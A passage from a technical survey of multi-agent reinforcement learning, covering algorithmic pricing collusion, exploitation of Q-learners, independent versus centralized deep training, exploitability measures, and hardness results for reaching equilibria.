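The main limitation is that the theorem assumes both players share a table. With separate tables, one player would usually be ready to cooperate before the other. It would earn 1.8 instead of 3.6 when it cooperated alone, and its estimate for cooperating would fall. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) in which learners with separate tables still cooperated most of the time, moving among several strategies but mostly playing Pavlov.

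### Are high prices a strategy or a mistake?

Competing firms face a similar dilemma, because each gains by undercutting a high price but all do better if nobody does. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, 2020) simulated firms that set prices by Q-learning. The firms learned to keep prices high and, according to Bertrand and colleagues, did so by rewarding high prices and punishing low ones. Calvano and colleagues also argued that high prices alone do not prove collusion, because badly designed algorithms might set them by mistake.

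Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) found evidence for the second explanation by simulating firms that always charge the price with the highest estimate. Prices stayed above the competitive level when the firms updated only the estimate for the price they had charged, but became competitive when they also updated the estimate for every other price, using what it would have earned.

Banchio and Mantegazza explain this with the prisoner's dilemma result. In their simplest example, two firms without costs charge either 0.5 or 2, and total demand is 3 minus the lower price. Each firm earns 1 if both charge the high price and 0.625 if both charge the low price, and a firm that undercuts alone earns 1.25. Firms that update only their estimate for the price they chose can get stuck at the high price, because that estimate comes entirely from rounds when both charged it. Firms that update their estimates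 for both prices always end at the low price. The result extends to the 100 prices that Asker and colleagues used. With a cost of 2 per unit, firms that update their estimates for all prices equally fast and explore a little end up at 2.03 or 2.13, the game's two equilibrium prices.

The same mistake can lead competitors to divide a market. Banchio and Mantegazza simulated two advertisers bidding for three keywords, where bidding on all three is a dominant strategy. In 18 of 50 runs, each learned not to bid on the other's brand name, and both earned 0.6 per round instead of 0.3.

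The best support for the strategic explanation is a theorem by Bertrand and colleagues, including Calvano, in which the players that correspond to the firms learn a rule from which neither gains by deviating. But the theorem covers only two actions and a shared Q-table, and extending it to price competition remains future work.

Market data may not be enough to tell the two explanations apart. Learners without memory also go through spells of low prices that look like punishment, and Banchio and Mantegazza consider the outcomes indistinguishable from those of firms that collude while observing each other imperfectly. A better test is to tell each learner what its other actions would have earned. This ends cooperation that rests on a wrong estimate, but it should leave Pavlov intact, because at that equilibrium the estimate for defecting is already correct. Auction platforms already give some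 feedback of this kind, such as the lowest bid that would have won.

Evidence from real markets is limited. Bertrand and colleagues cite a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, in which pricing software raised margins only where several competitors had adopted it. This result is consistent with either explanation.

### Playing against a known Q-learner

A player who knows that its opponent is a Q-learner can earn more by exploiting it than by learning alongside it. Suppose the opponent in the prisoner's dilemma with $g = 1.8$ never explores and ignores future payoffs. The exploiter defects whenever the opponent does, which brings the opponent's estimate for defecting down to 2. After that, the exploiter only has to keep the opponent's estimate for cooperating above 2. That estimate rises about eight times as much when the exploiter cooperates as it falls when the exploiter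 defects, so the exploiter needs to cooperate in only slightly more than one round in nine. The opponent then always cooperates and earns about 2 per round, while the exploiter earns about 3.78. Both would earn 3.6 under mutual cooperation, so the exploiter gains about 0.18 per round and the opponent loses about 1.6.

Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin (2024) turned this into a general method in *Strategizing against Q-learners*. The exploiter knows the learner's payoffs, step size and starting estimates, and sees every action, so it can calculate the learner's current estimates exactly. Those estimates determine how the learner will act and change according to a known rule, so the exploiter faces a decision process whose state is the learner's table of estimates. Their learner uses smoothed replies with a temperature of 0.01, which are almost greedy.

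They rounded the estimates to a grid and computed the best strategy with $\gamma = 0.8$. In a prisoner's dilemma, the exploiter's discounted payoff, multiplied by $1-\gamma$, was 0.205, up from 0.104 when it used Q-learning, and the share of cooperation fell from 95% to 60%. In a zero-sum game with four actions each, the payoff rose from 0.447 to 0.534. Their bound on the rounding error is too loose to explain this success. For two actions, payoffs between −1 and 1 and a grid of 100 intervals per estimate, the bound is about 350, although no discounted payoff can exceed 5.

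A modelling player can help or hurt Q-learners, depending on its interests. When one joined two Q-learners who shared its interests, all three earned 0.240 on average instead of 0.159, because it steered the learners to a better joint action. When its interests were opposed to theirs, the learners' average fell from 0.147 to 0.081. Two modelling players with opposite interests face a zero-sum stochastic game whose states are the learners' estimates, and they can solve a rounded version of it with Shapley's method.

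Arslantas, Donmez and colleagues (2025), in *Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes*, extended the approach to a game with several states. An attacker and a Q-learning defender compete over three connected servers, each either compromised or not, which gives eight states. The attacker must track the defender's estimate for every state and action. These are too many for a grid, so it uses a neural network to judge how good each table of estimates is for it. This modelling attacker earned more than an attacker that used Q-learning, and also more than one that knew the defender's estimates but maximised only its immediate payoff. Part of its advantage therefore comes from steering what the defender learns. More exploration by the defender narrowed the gap between the modelling attacker and the Q-learning attacker, because a defender that acts more randomly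 is harder to steer. It also raised the modelling attacker's payoff, because such a defender protects the servers less well.

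## Independent learners with neural networks

The attacker in the security game needed a neural network because the defender's table of estimates was too large for a grid. Ordinary learners have the same problem in most sizable games. In *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026) count 11.3 million states in a chase between two predators and two prey on an 8×8 grid. After 200,000 episodes, their Q-learners had visited only about half of these states, most of them once or twice.

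A network replaces the table with a function $Q(s,a;\theta)$ that gives an estimate for every state, including states the player has never seen. Each update changes the weights $\theta$, which shifts the estimates for many states at once. The proofs in earlier sections rely on each table entry moving towards its own target, so none of them applies directly. Rawat notes that even a single learner has no global convergence guarantees outside the tabular case. The evidence for large games is therefore mostly experimental.

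### Stored experience goes out of date

Deep Q-learning stores each transition (state, action, reward and next state) in a replay memory and trains the network on random batches drawn from it. This reuses data and stops the network from overfitting to the latest transitions. An old transition is as valid as a new one for a single agent in a fixed environment, but when the other players are also learning, it reflects how they used to behave.

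In the earlier example, "go" reaches the good state with probability 0.86 while Player 2 prefers L and 0.14 after Player 2 switches to R. If 80% of Player 1's memory predates the switch, the probability estimated from that memory is about 0.72. Player 1 then keeps choosing "go", although "wait" would succeed half the time.

Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) describe this problem in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Earlier researchers had limited the replay memory to recent experience or switched it off, which wastes data and can make training unstable. Foerster and colleagues tried two other remedies.

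One is to weight each stored transition by how likely the others would be to act the same way now:

$$w = \frac{\pi^{-i}_{\text{now}}(a^{-i}|s)}{\pi^{-i}_{\text{then}}(a^{-i}|s)},$$

where $a^{-i}$ stands for the other players' actions. If Player 2 used to play L 95% of the time and now plays it 5% of the time, a stored L counts 0.053 and a stored R counts 19. On average this gives exactly the right mixture, but it is noisy. Among 1,000 old transitions, about 50 carry 95% of the weight, so the whole set is worth only about 55 fresh ones. Foerster and colleagues capped the weights at 2, which in this example would leave R with two thirds of the total weight instead of 95%. The method also needs the other players' action probabilities. Researchers have these in a simulator, but an independent learner does not.

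The other remedy stores the training iteration and exploration rate with each transition and gives them to the network as extra inputs. Foerster and colleagues call these inputs a fingerprint. The other players' strategies follow a single path during training, so the fingerprint is enough to distinguish their earlier strategies from their later ones. The network can then learn that "go" was good early and bad later, instead of averaging the two.

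They tested both remedies, importance weights and fingerprints, on teams of three or five StarCraft marines fighting equal-sized teams controlled by the game's AI. Learners without a replay memory did worst in every setting, so replaying obsolete experience was better than replaying none. In networks that see only the current observation, importance weights helped slightly and fingerprints helped a great deal. Recurrent networks, which remember the episode so far, gained less, and nothing with three marines, because they could already infer the stage of training from how randomly the units had been moving.

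*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) removes the need for the memory by running many copies of the environment in parallel, so that every batch comes from current behaviour, and by normalising the signals inside the network to keep training stable. But its multi-agent version trains the sum of the players' Q-values jointly, so its results do not show that fully independent Q-learners can do without a memory.

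### Independent and central training, 2020 and 2021

Policy-gradient learners mostly avoid the problem because they train on fresh data. The most common such method is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each batch can move the policy. Let $\rho$ be the new probability of an action divided by the old one, and let $A$ estimate how much better the action is than the player's average. PPO maximises the average of

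$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\,A\big),$$

where clip keeps $\rho$ between 0.8 and 1.2. Raising a good action's probability by more than 20%, or cutting a bad one's by more than 20%, brings no further gain. A greedy player with an exploration rate of 0.1 can go from playing R 5% of the time to 95% in one stage. A PPO player who stops where the gain stops needs about seven batches, which gives its partner time to adjust.

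Independent PPO (IPPO) gives each player a value estimate based on its own observations. The main alternative, MAPPO, uses a central critic that takes the whole state as input during training, but each player still acts on its own observations after training. QMIX also uses central training, and combines the players' Q-values into one team value.

In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) ran IPPO on 16 StarCraft battle maps. After 10 million steps, its median win rate on the corridor map was 80%, compared with 0% for MAPPO. On two other hard maps, IPPO won 60% to MAPPO's 9% and 90% to MAPPO's 80%, and on two easy maps both methods won essentially every battle. The MAPPO figures came from another group's paper, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues do not report how many runs each median is based on. They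 also adjusted IPPO's settings from map to map. But when they gave their own learners a central critic, performance on the hard maps also fell.

Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, compared nine algorithms more evenly on 25 tasks, with five runs each and one codebase. The table gives the average return at the best point in training for six of the tasks. In the foraging task, players must combine their strength to collect food. In the warehouse, robots earn a reward only for delivering a requested shelf.

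| Task | Independent Q-learning | IPPO | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty game, $k=-100$ (best possible 250) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Climbing game (best possible 275) | 195 | 175 | 175 | 175 |
| StarCraft, corridor | 15.7 | 18.0 | 17.1 | 16.5 |
| StarCraft, MMM2 | 13.7 | 11.4 | 17.8 | 18.4 |
| Foraging, 4 players, 5 items (best possible 1) | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Small warehouse, 4 robots | 0.14 | 19.8 | 27.0 | 0.06 |

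On corridor, where IPPO had earlier won 80% to 0%, the two PPO methods were statistically indistinguishable. Across all tasks, IPPO was competitive but generally somewhat behind MAPPO.

Papoudakis and colleagues blame outdated replay data for much of independent Q-learning's weakness in tasks that need close coordination. The warehouse scores do not show whether this is right, because QMIX, which trains centrally but also uses a replay memory, learned nothing there either. The PPO methods also received ten times as much data to compensate for not reusing it.

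### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Central training remains the dominant approach, according to McAlinden, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*. Recent comparisons do not show that it is generally better:

- In simulated battles, *TABX* (2026) finds IPPO and MAPPO both strong in most scenarios, with IPPO ahead in three. QMIX beats independent Q-learning in several.
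- In a model of the European power market, *EU-ETS under attack?* (2026) reports similar results for IPPO and MAPPO over three runs per scenario. The central critic's memory needs grew quickly with the number of players.
- In games that mix cooperation and competition, *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) finds independent learners equal or better where sustained reciprocity pays. Central training wins where players must coordinate or prevent free-riding.

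Results on the warehouse task show how easily such rankings can change. Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026), in *Coordination Matters*, trained both PPO methods for 40 million steps with five runs each, as Papoudakis and colleagues had. In the small warehouse with four robots, IPPO made 2.7 deliveries per episode and MAPPO 0.12. This reversed the earlier order, and both scores were far below the earlier ones on nominally the same task. Version and settings evidently matter at least as much as the critic. Success on one benchmark is also a poor guide to success on another. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, found that many methods that led on StarCraft and simulated football could fall behind standard ones on other cooperative tasks.

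### Why they often do well, and what still defeats them

Small policy steps explain part of the success. When Schroeder de Witt and colleagues removed policy clipping, their learners did poorly on all six maps they checked. Lowering the learning rate instead did not restore performance, so clipping does more than slow the learners down. The researchers suggest that it blocks occasional very harmful updates that would disrupt the other learners.

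The players also usually share one network, which receives each player's identity as an extra input. They learn from each other's data, so they are less independent than the learners in earlier sections. Papoudakis and colleagues found that sharing raised average returns in every environment except the one-state games, and raised them most where rewards were rare.

The tasks also suit independent learning. All players receive the same reward, so one player's improvement helps the rest. The policy-gradient theorems for potential games rely on the same fact, though they do not cover these networks. On the StarCraft maps the enemy follows a fixed program, so no opponent is learning to exploit the team. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that a long battle breaks one hard simultaneous choice into a series of easier ones.

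The penalty game lacks such help. In the versions with $k$ between −25 and −100, all nine algorithms, including those with a central critic, earned 50 out of 250. That is 2 per round for 25 rounds, the payoff when both players choose the safe action b. Matignon and colleagues' tabular Q-learners had reached a good equilibrium in 97% of trials at $k=-100$ with a well-chosen cooling schedule, so the obstacle seems to be exploration, not independence. IPPO also failed on a stag hunt in which a player who attacks alone is penalized.

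Independent learners also struggle when they cannot see what their partners are doing. In the warehouse, four robots can block each other in narrow passages, and MAPPO's central critic helped there. With two robots, which rarely get stuck, the scores were almost equal, at 20.2 for IPPO and 21.2 for MAPPO.

### Reward and exploitability

None of these cooperative benchmarks tests whether the learners have reached an equilibrium, and a return curve does not distinguish a poor equilibrium from a failure to reach one. In the penalty game, the learners reached an equilibrium where both choose b, since a player who switches alone earns 0 instead of 2, but they earned only a fifth of what was possible. In the climbing game, independent Q-learning's average of 195 and reported spread of 67.8 are consistent with two runs at 275, one at 175 and two at 125. A score of 125 means that both players chose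 c, which is not an equilibrium because one of them could gain by switching.

Algorithms with similar returns can behave quite differently. Cardei and colleagues compared pairs of algorithms on a task-sharing problem and found 121 pairs whose returns differed by at most 1%. In 38 of those pairs, one team lost at least twice as many turns as the other to players choosing the same job.

In a zero-sum game the reward says even less. Two copies of a player who always chooses rock draw every round and earn 0, as two perfect players would. The usual measure is exploitability, which Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define as

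$$\text{expl}(\pi) = \frac{\max_{\pi'_1} J(\pi'_1, \pi_2) - \min_{\pi'_2} J(\pi_1, \pi'_2)}{2},$$

where $J$ is Player 1's expected payoff. This is half the gap from the section on fictitious play, and it is zero only at an equilibrium. For the two rock players it is 1, the worst possible. With more than two players, *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averages what each could gain by deviating alone. An average of 0.1 among five players could then hide a gain of 0.5 for one of them.

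Rudolph and colleagues computed exploitability exactly in five games with hidden information, such as liar's dice and tic-tac-toe with concealed moves. Each game has between 6 million and 27 million distinct situations in which a player may have to act. Over about 7,000 training runs, they compared PPO and two similar methods in self-play with four more elaborate algorithms, including one based on fictitious play. After tuning, the elaborate algorithms did not outperform the simple ones. These results are good evidence for self-play, which is closely related to independent learning because each side treats the other as part of its environment.

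This result depended on tuning, however, including a larger bonus for random play than is usual in single-agent tasks. The bonus works much like a smoothed reply. Rudolph and colleagues also warn that four of their games resemble each other and that they tested only one version of each family of rivals. *BluffJAX* (2026), which tested PPO in two small poker games, found that adding fictitious play did lower exploitability, though not to zero in the larger game. The results need not conflict, because playing a small game well takes precision in a few situations that recur constantly, while playing a large one well takes sensible play in situations the learner has never met.

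When a game is too large for an exact calculation, researchers freeze the learned policy and train a new player to beat it. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) did this with search and reinforcement learning, and its method learned to exploit an agent trained with AlphaZero, the self-play system for board games. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained exploiters against successive versions of one agent in a three-player version of liar's poker. The exploiters earned about 1.0 per round against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones. A player who won every round with a successful bid would earn 2 per round.

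The method can reveal weaknesses but cannot show that a policy has none, because a better exploiter might find more. *NashDreamer* (2026) therefore trains ten exploiters against each policy and reports the result of the most successful one. It also checks whether the exploiter earns at least as much as the policy it replaces. When the paper averaged the results over the ten exploiters instead, two of one algorithm's ten training runs failed this check, which suggests the exploiters had not trained long enough.

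## Why no simple rule reaches equilibrium in every game

Learning rules have been proved to converge only in particular families of games, such as zero-sum, identical-interest or weakly acyclic games. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, showed that no rule in a large class reaches equilibrium in every game. Earlier failures, such as that of fictitious play in Shapley's three-action game, involved rules that move players towards better replies. Hart and Mas-Colell assumed only that a player's rule does not use the other players' payoffs.

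### Rules that ignore other players' payoffs

Let $x$ list the current mixed strategies of all players in a one-state game, and let $u^i$ be player $i$'s payoff table. Hart and Mas-Colell call a rule uncoupled if it has the form

$$\frac{dx^i}{dt} = F^i(x;\,u^i).$$

Player $i$'s reaction may depend in any way on everyone's current strategies and its own payoffs, but not on another player's payoffs. The continuous-time version of fictitious play has this form, where $x$ is the average of past play. Without the restriction the problem is trivial, because each player could compute the equilibrium from all the payoff tables and move straight towards it.

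Hart and Mas-Colell considered families of games in which every game has exactly one equilibrium, which should be the easiest case. A rule succeeds on a family if, in each of its games, play stays at the equilibrium once there and converges to it from every starting point. They also required $F$ to be smooth and small deviations from equilibrium to die out exponentially. Greedy replies can change abruptly, so the theorem does not cover fictitious play, but Shapley's game shows that fictitious play can also fail to reach equilibrium.

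### Three players in a circle

In the main example, which James Jordan introduced in 1993, three players each choose A or B. Player 1 wants to differ from Player 2, Player 2 from Player 3, and Player 3 from Player 1. Player $i$ earns nothing if it matches the player it wants to differ from. Otherwise, it earns 1 for playing B and $a^i$ for playing A, where $a^i$ is close to 1.

All three cannot succeed at once, so the game has no equilibrium without randomising. In the only equilibrium, each player must leave the player who is trying to differ from it indifferent. If $x^i$ is the probability that player $i$ plays A, this gives

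$$x^1 = \frac{a^3}{1+a^3}, \qquad x^2 = \frac{a^1}{1+a^1}, \qquad x^3 = \frac{a^2}{1+a^2}.$$

Player 1's equilibrium strategy therefore depends only on Player 3's payoff, which Player 1's rule cannot use.

Suppose some uncoupled rule reached equilibrium in all these games. When every $a^i$ equals 1, each player plays A half the time at equilibrium. Raising $a^3$ to 1.04 moves the equilibrium to $x^1 = 0.51$ and leaves the other two players at 0.5, so the rule must keep all three players there. Player 1's own payoffs have not changed, so Player 1 must also stay put at $(0.51, 0.5, 0.5)$ in the original game, where that point is not an equilibrium. The same holds for any value of $x^1$ near 0.5, so Player 1 never corrects a small deviation of its own, and neither do the other two players.

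A similar argument shows that Player 1 cannot react to Player 3's deviations either. Writing $d^i$ for player $i$'s deviation from 0.5, the rule near the equilibrium must be

$$\frac{d}{dt}d^1 = k_1 d^2, \qquad \frac{d}{dt}d^2 = k_2 d^3, \qquad \frac{d}{dt}d^3 = k_3 d^1$$

for some constants $k_1, k_2, k_3$. Such a system has three growth rates $\lambda$, the solutions of $\lambda^3 = k_1k_2k_3$. If the product is not zero, at least one solution has a positive real part, so some deviations grow. If it is zero, all the rates are zero and deviations do not die out. For players who shift away from A when their target plays it more, we can take each constant to be −1. The rates are then −1 and $0.5 \pm 0.87i$, and deviations spiral outwards, doubling about every 1.4 units of time.

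The same contradiction arises even if the numbers $a^i$ must stay arbitrarily close to 1, so the theorem also holds for a narrow range of games.

Uncoupled rules can fail even when no player is indifferent at equilibrium. In Hart and Mas-Colell's other example, two players each pick a point in a disc. Near the centre, each wants to be at twice the other's position. The only equilibrium is for both to choose the centre, and either would lose by moving away alone. An uncoupled rule must draw a player towards its best reply whenever the other stands still, since the other's payoffs might give it a reason to stay there. If both start at the same point 0.01 from the centre, each is drawn towards a point 0.02 from the centre, so both move farther from equilibrium.

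### Why zero-sum games escape

The proof changes Player 3's payoffs without changing Player 1's. This is impossible in a two-player zero-sum game, where each player's payoffs are the negative of the other's. If Player 1's payoff in matching pennies rises from 1 to 2 when both coins show heads, its equilibrium probability of heads falls from 1/2 to 2/5, but its own payoff table has also changed. In such games, a player's own payoffs determine its equilibrium strategies. Games with identical interests are similar because all players share the same payoff table.

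Players do not need to know which kind of game they are in. The theorem concerns the set of games in which a rule must succeed, and a rule can succeed in every zero-sum game without being designed for zero-sum games. Sayin and colleagues still had to deal with the theorem in their proof for zero-sum stochastic games, because their auxiliary stage games are not zero-sum at first.

A rule may also avoid the theorem by tracking more than the current strategies. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) studies learners who also anticipate where strategies are heading. In one example, such learners can reach a mixed equilibrium that ordinary learners miss, but they cannot reach the same equilibrium in a second game where the payoff tables are the same and the players face different opponents.

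### Two states and average payoffs

The zero-sum results for stochastic games also rely on discounting. Schoenmakers, Flesch and Thuijsman (2007) give an example with two states and two actions per player in which fictitious play need not converge to a stationary equilibrium when players care about their long-run average payoff. Sayin and colleagues contrast this with one-state games with two actions per player, where fictitious play converges if players break ties suitably, so adding a second state can be enough to prevent convergence.

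Part of the difficulty is that small changes in strategy can change average payoffs sharply. Suppose a player earns 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, and at each stage the game moves from state 1 to state 2 with probability $p$ and back with probability $q$. The average payoff is then $q/(p+q)$. With $p = 0.01$, lowering $q$ from 0.01 to 0.001 cuts it from 0.5 to 0.09. With $\gamma = 3/4$ and payoffs multiplied by $1-\gamma$, the same change lowers the value of starting in state 1 only from 0.972 to 0.971. Discounting also makes Shapley's operator a contraction, a property that disappears as $\gamma$ approaches 1. For these reasons, the example does not show that fictitious play fails in discounted games.

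### Equilibria that are hard to find

Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem does not cover players who use each other's payoffs. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) proves that in some games no continuous-time or discrete-time dynamics converge to equilibrium. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity*, point out that such results relied on degenerate games. They show that convergent dynamics exist for all other games, but conjecture that none of these dynamics can be computed efficiently unless P = PPAD, and they confirm this for three families of dynamics.

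PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution and whose proposed solutions are easy to check. Its defining problem is End of the Line. The input describes a network of up to $2^n$ points, each with at most one arrow in and one arrow out. It does so with two short programs that give the points before and after any point. One known point has an arrow out but none in. The line that begins there must stop somewhere, and the task is to find an end of a line other than the known one. Following the arrows always works, but with $n = 50$ it could take about $10^{15}$ steps.

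PPAD contains every problem of this kind that an efficient algorithm can translate into End of the Line. A problem is PPAD-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in the class. Nobody has found such an algorithm or proved that none exists.

Finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game is already PPAD-hard, so a natural alternative is to look for something weaker, such as a coarse correlated equilibrium. In this kind of equilibrium, players may follow a shared random signal, and no player would gain by deciding in advance to ignore it. For example, suppose a signal tells both players of rock-paper-scissors to play the same action, chosen uniformly at random. Each earns 0, and a player who instead commits to a fixed action also earns 0 on average, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is weak because a player told to play rock knows that the opponent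 will too, and would win by switching to paper.

Linear programming finds coarse correlated equilibria efficiently in one-state games. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* that finding one with a stationary joint strategy in a stochastic game is PPAD-hard, even with two players, a discount factor of 1/2 and a fixed margin of error.

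Daskalakis and colleagues use turn-based games, in which only one player has a choice in each state. A signal then has nothing to coordinate, so every coarse correlated equilibrium amounts to an ordinary equilibrium. The proof encodes a circuit as a game, with a few states for each gate. Each wire's value is the probability that a player takes a certain action in a state, and the payoffs make any other value unprofitable. The payoffs in the two-state game of the first section similarly force Player 2 to send with probability 5/12. The circuit may contain loops, so nobody can simply evaluate it from inputs to outputs. With only two players, the payoffs required for one gate could conflict with those for another, so they rearrange the circuit to prevent this.

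A learning rule that reached a stationary equilibrium of every game in a reasonable number of simple steps would be an efficient algorithm for computing these equilibria. No such algorithm exists unless P = PPAD, even if players tell each other all their payoffs. This result leaves open whether a rule could converge slowly in every game, and how often hard games occur in practice.

The result above requires that no player gain by deviating from any state. A weaker requirement is that no player gain on average over a distribution of starting states. For this version, Daskalakis and colleagues proved hardness outright only when the permitted error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of states. For a fixed error, they relied on the PCP for PPAD conjecture, which holds that finding values that approximately satisfy all but a small fixed fraction of a circuit's gates is PPAD-hard. OpenAI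 has announced a proof of the conjecture, which would remove this assumption, though *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) still treats it as a hypothesis.

Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* that computing these equilibria remains PPAD-hard even if control does not alternate and one player determines every transition, as long as both players affect the payoffs. Fictitious play converges in single-controller games with zero-sum or identical payoffs, so the payoff structure matters more there than who controls the transitions. Farina and colleagues add that a contraction proof like Shapley's is unlikely to exist for coarse correlated equilibria, because it would place the problem in a smaller complexity class than complexity theorists expect.

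### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was the conjecture that 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for $n$ variables to satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each, takes at least $2^{\varepsilon n}$ time for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a deterministic algorithm with a computer-checked proof. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time of the new algorithms as $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$. For a million variables, the factor $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ is about 0.97 before constants, so the saving matters mainly in theory.

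None of the hardness theorems above relies on ETH. A proof of PPAD-hardness translates one problem into another, which requires no assumption about how long either takes to solve. Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem does not involve computing time.

Some sharper bounds for one-shot games, reviewed in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026), do assume that a problem takes a specific amount of time to solve. In a two-player game where each player has $N$ actions, a known algorithm finds an equilibrium to within a fixed error in time $N^{O(\log N)}$. No algorithm can be substantially faster if PCP for PPAD and ETH for PPAD both hold. ETH for PPAD is the assumption that End of the Line takes time roughly $2^n$.

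The new algorithms apply to End of the Line, since it can be rewritten as a 3-SAT problem of proportional size. But as Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, ETH for PPAD already allows savings of this size in the exponent, so the refutation does not contradict it.

An older lower bound for free games, in which two cooperating players answer independently chosen questions, does lose its stated support because it assumed ETH itself. Brunner and colleagues propose replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which rules out only algorithms that take time $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$ on formulas of length $L$. The new algorithms are too slow to contradict this hypothesis. Brunner and colleagues show that many bounds based on ETH still hold under it with a slightly smaller exponent, and the bound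 for free games may well be one of them.

### Searching at random

Uncoupled players can find equilibria if they search at random. In regret testing, which Foster and Young proposed in 2006, a player keeps one mixed strategy for many rounds while occasionally trying each action. The player then compares what each action earned with what the strategy earned. If some action did better by more than a set tolerance, the player draws a new strategy at random. Otherwise it keeps the old one. The player needs only its own payoffs and can be unaware that it has an opponent.

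Random search for an equilibrium can take a very long time. In matching pennies, a random pair of strategies satisfies both players about once in 100 draws with a tolerance of 0.1, and about once in 10,000 with a tolerance of 0.01. If a stochastic game had five states, each requiring this kind of match at a tolerance of 0.1, the chance per draw would be about one in ten billion. Players who keep experimenting also never settle permanently, because an unlucky test can make them abandon an equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell describe an earlier procedure by Foster and Young that stays close to equilibrium most of the time but leaves it infinitely often.

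Memory helps when the game has an equilibrium without randomisation. *Self-stabilizing uncoupled dynamics* (2014) proves that players who react deterministically to only the latest actions fail to reach such an equilibrium in some two-player games that have one. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) explains a similar result for players who may randomise. A player who is already making a best reply must keep the same action, because the others' payoffs might make the current actions the only equilibrium. As a result, players who need to change their actions for the game to reach equilibrium may never do so.

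Hart and Mas-Colell showed in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that remembering two rounds is enough to reach a pure equilibrium in any game that has one. A player repeats its action if everyone did the same thing in both rounds and its action was a best reply, and otherwise chooses at random. Even a player whose action was a best reply therefore keeps choosing at random until everyone repeats their actions. With ten players, two actions each and a single equilibrium, the players must play that equilibrium twice in a row by chance, which takes about a million rounds.

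No uncoupled rule can avoid long waits of this kind in every game, because players learn about each other's payoffs only through each other's actions, and each round reveals little. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that with $n$ players and two actions each, any uncoupled rule needs a number of rounds exponential in $n$ to reach even an approximate equilibrium in every game. The bound comes from how much information the players must exchange, so it requires no assumption about computing time.

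These are worst cases. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* also proves that ordinary best replies with inertia reach an equilibrium in most large games that have one in which no player randomises. The share of such games in which they fail shrinks exponentially with the number of players.

Satisficing learners, who keep a policy as long as it is nearly a best reply, also give up the greedy reply. They search at random for new policies, which makes them slower too. Chasparis adopts a weaker goal: his players tremble with a fixed small probability, and his guarantees describe how play is distributed in the long run.

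### Settling for a weaker target

Uncoupled rules that converge to correlated equilibria do exist for one-state games. Hart and Mas-Colell conclude that there must be "some coordination either in the equilibrium concept or in the dynamic". In a stochastic game, what the players can reach efficiently also depends on what their joint strategy may depend on:

| The joint strategy may depend on | Finding a coarse correlated equilibrium |
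|---|---|
| the current state only | PPAD-hard |
| the state and the number of stages played | polynomial time |
| the whole history of play | polynomial time |

V-learning belongs in the last row. Each player estimates what each state is worth at each stage and picks its actions with a no-regret algorithm, whose average payoff approaches that of the best fixed action in hindsight. The players do not need to know each other's payoffs or actions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that the amount of data needed grows with the largest number of actions any one player has. With ten players and five actions each, that number is 5, while there are almost ten million joint actions.

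The players give up a simple strategy in return. To use what they have learned, they jointly pick a random earlier visit to the current state and act as they did then. At the next stage they pick again, but only from visits earlier than the one they just picked. Their behaviour therefore depends on the history of play and on a shared source of randomness. As in the rock-paper-scissors example, a player who knows its instruction may gain by disobeying it.

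Daskalakis and colleagues showed how to learn strategies that depend only on the state and the stage. Discounting makes distant payoffs negligible, so their players stop after a fixed number of stages, about nine for $\gamma = 3/4$ and an error of 0.1. They learn the last stage first and work backwards, so the continuation payoffs at each stage are already fixed. The players need shared randomness and must explore with strategies that reach each state often enough. In the two-state game of the first section, this method produces the cycle of keeping and sending described earlier, without the random choices that the stationary equilibrium requires.

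The number of episodes needed is of order

$$\frac{|S|^3\, m}{(1-\gamma)^{10}\,\epsilon^3},$$

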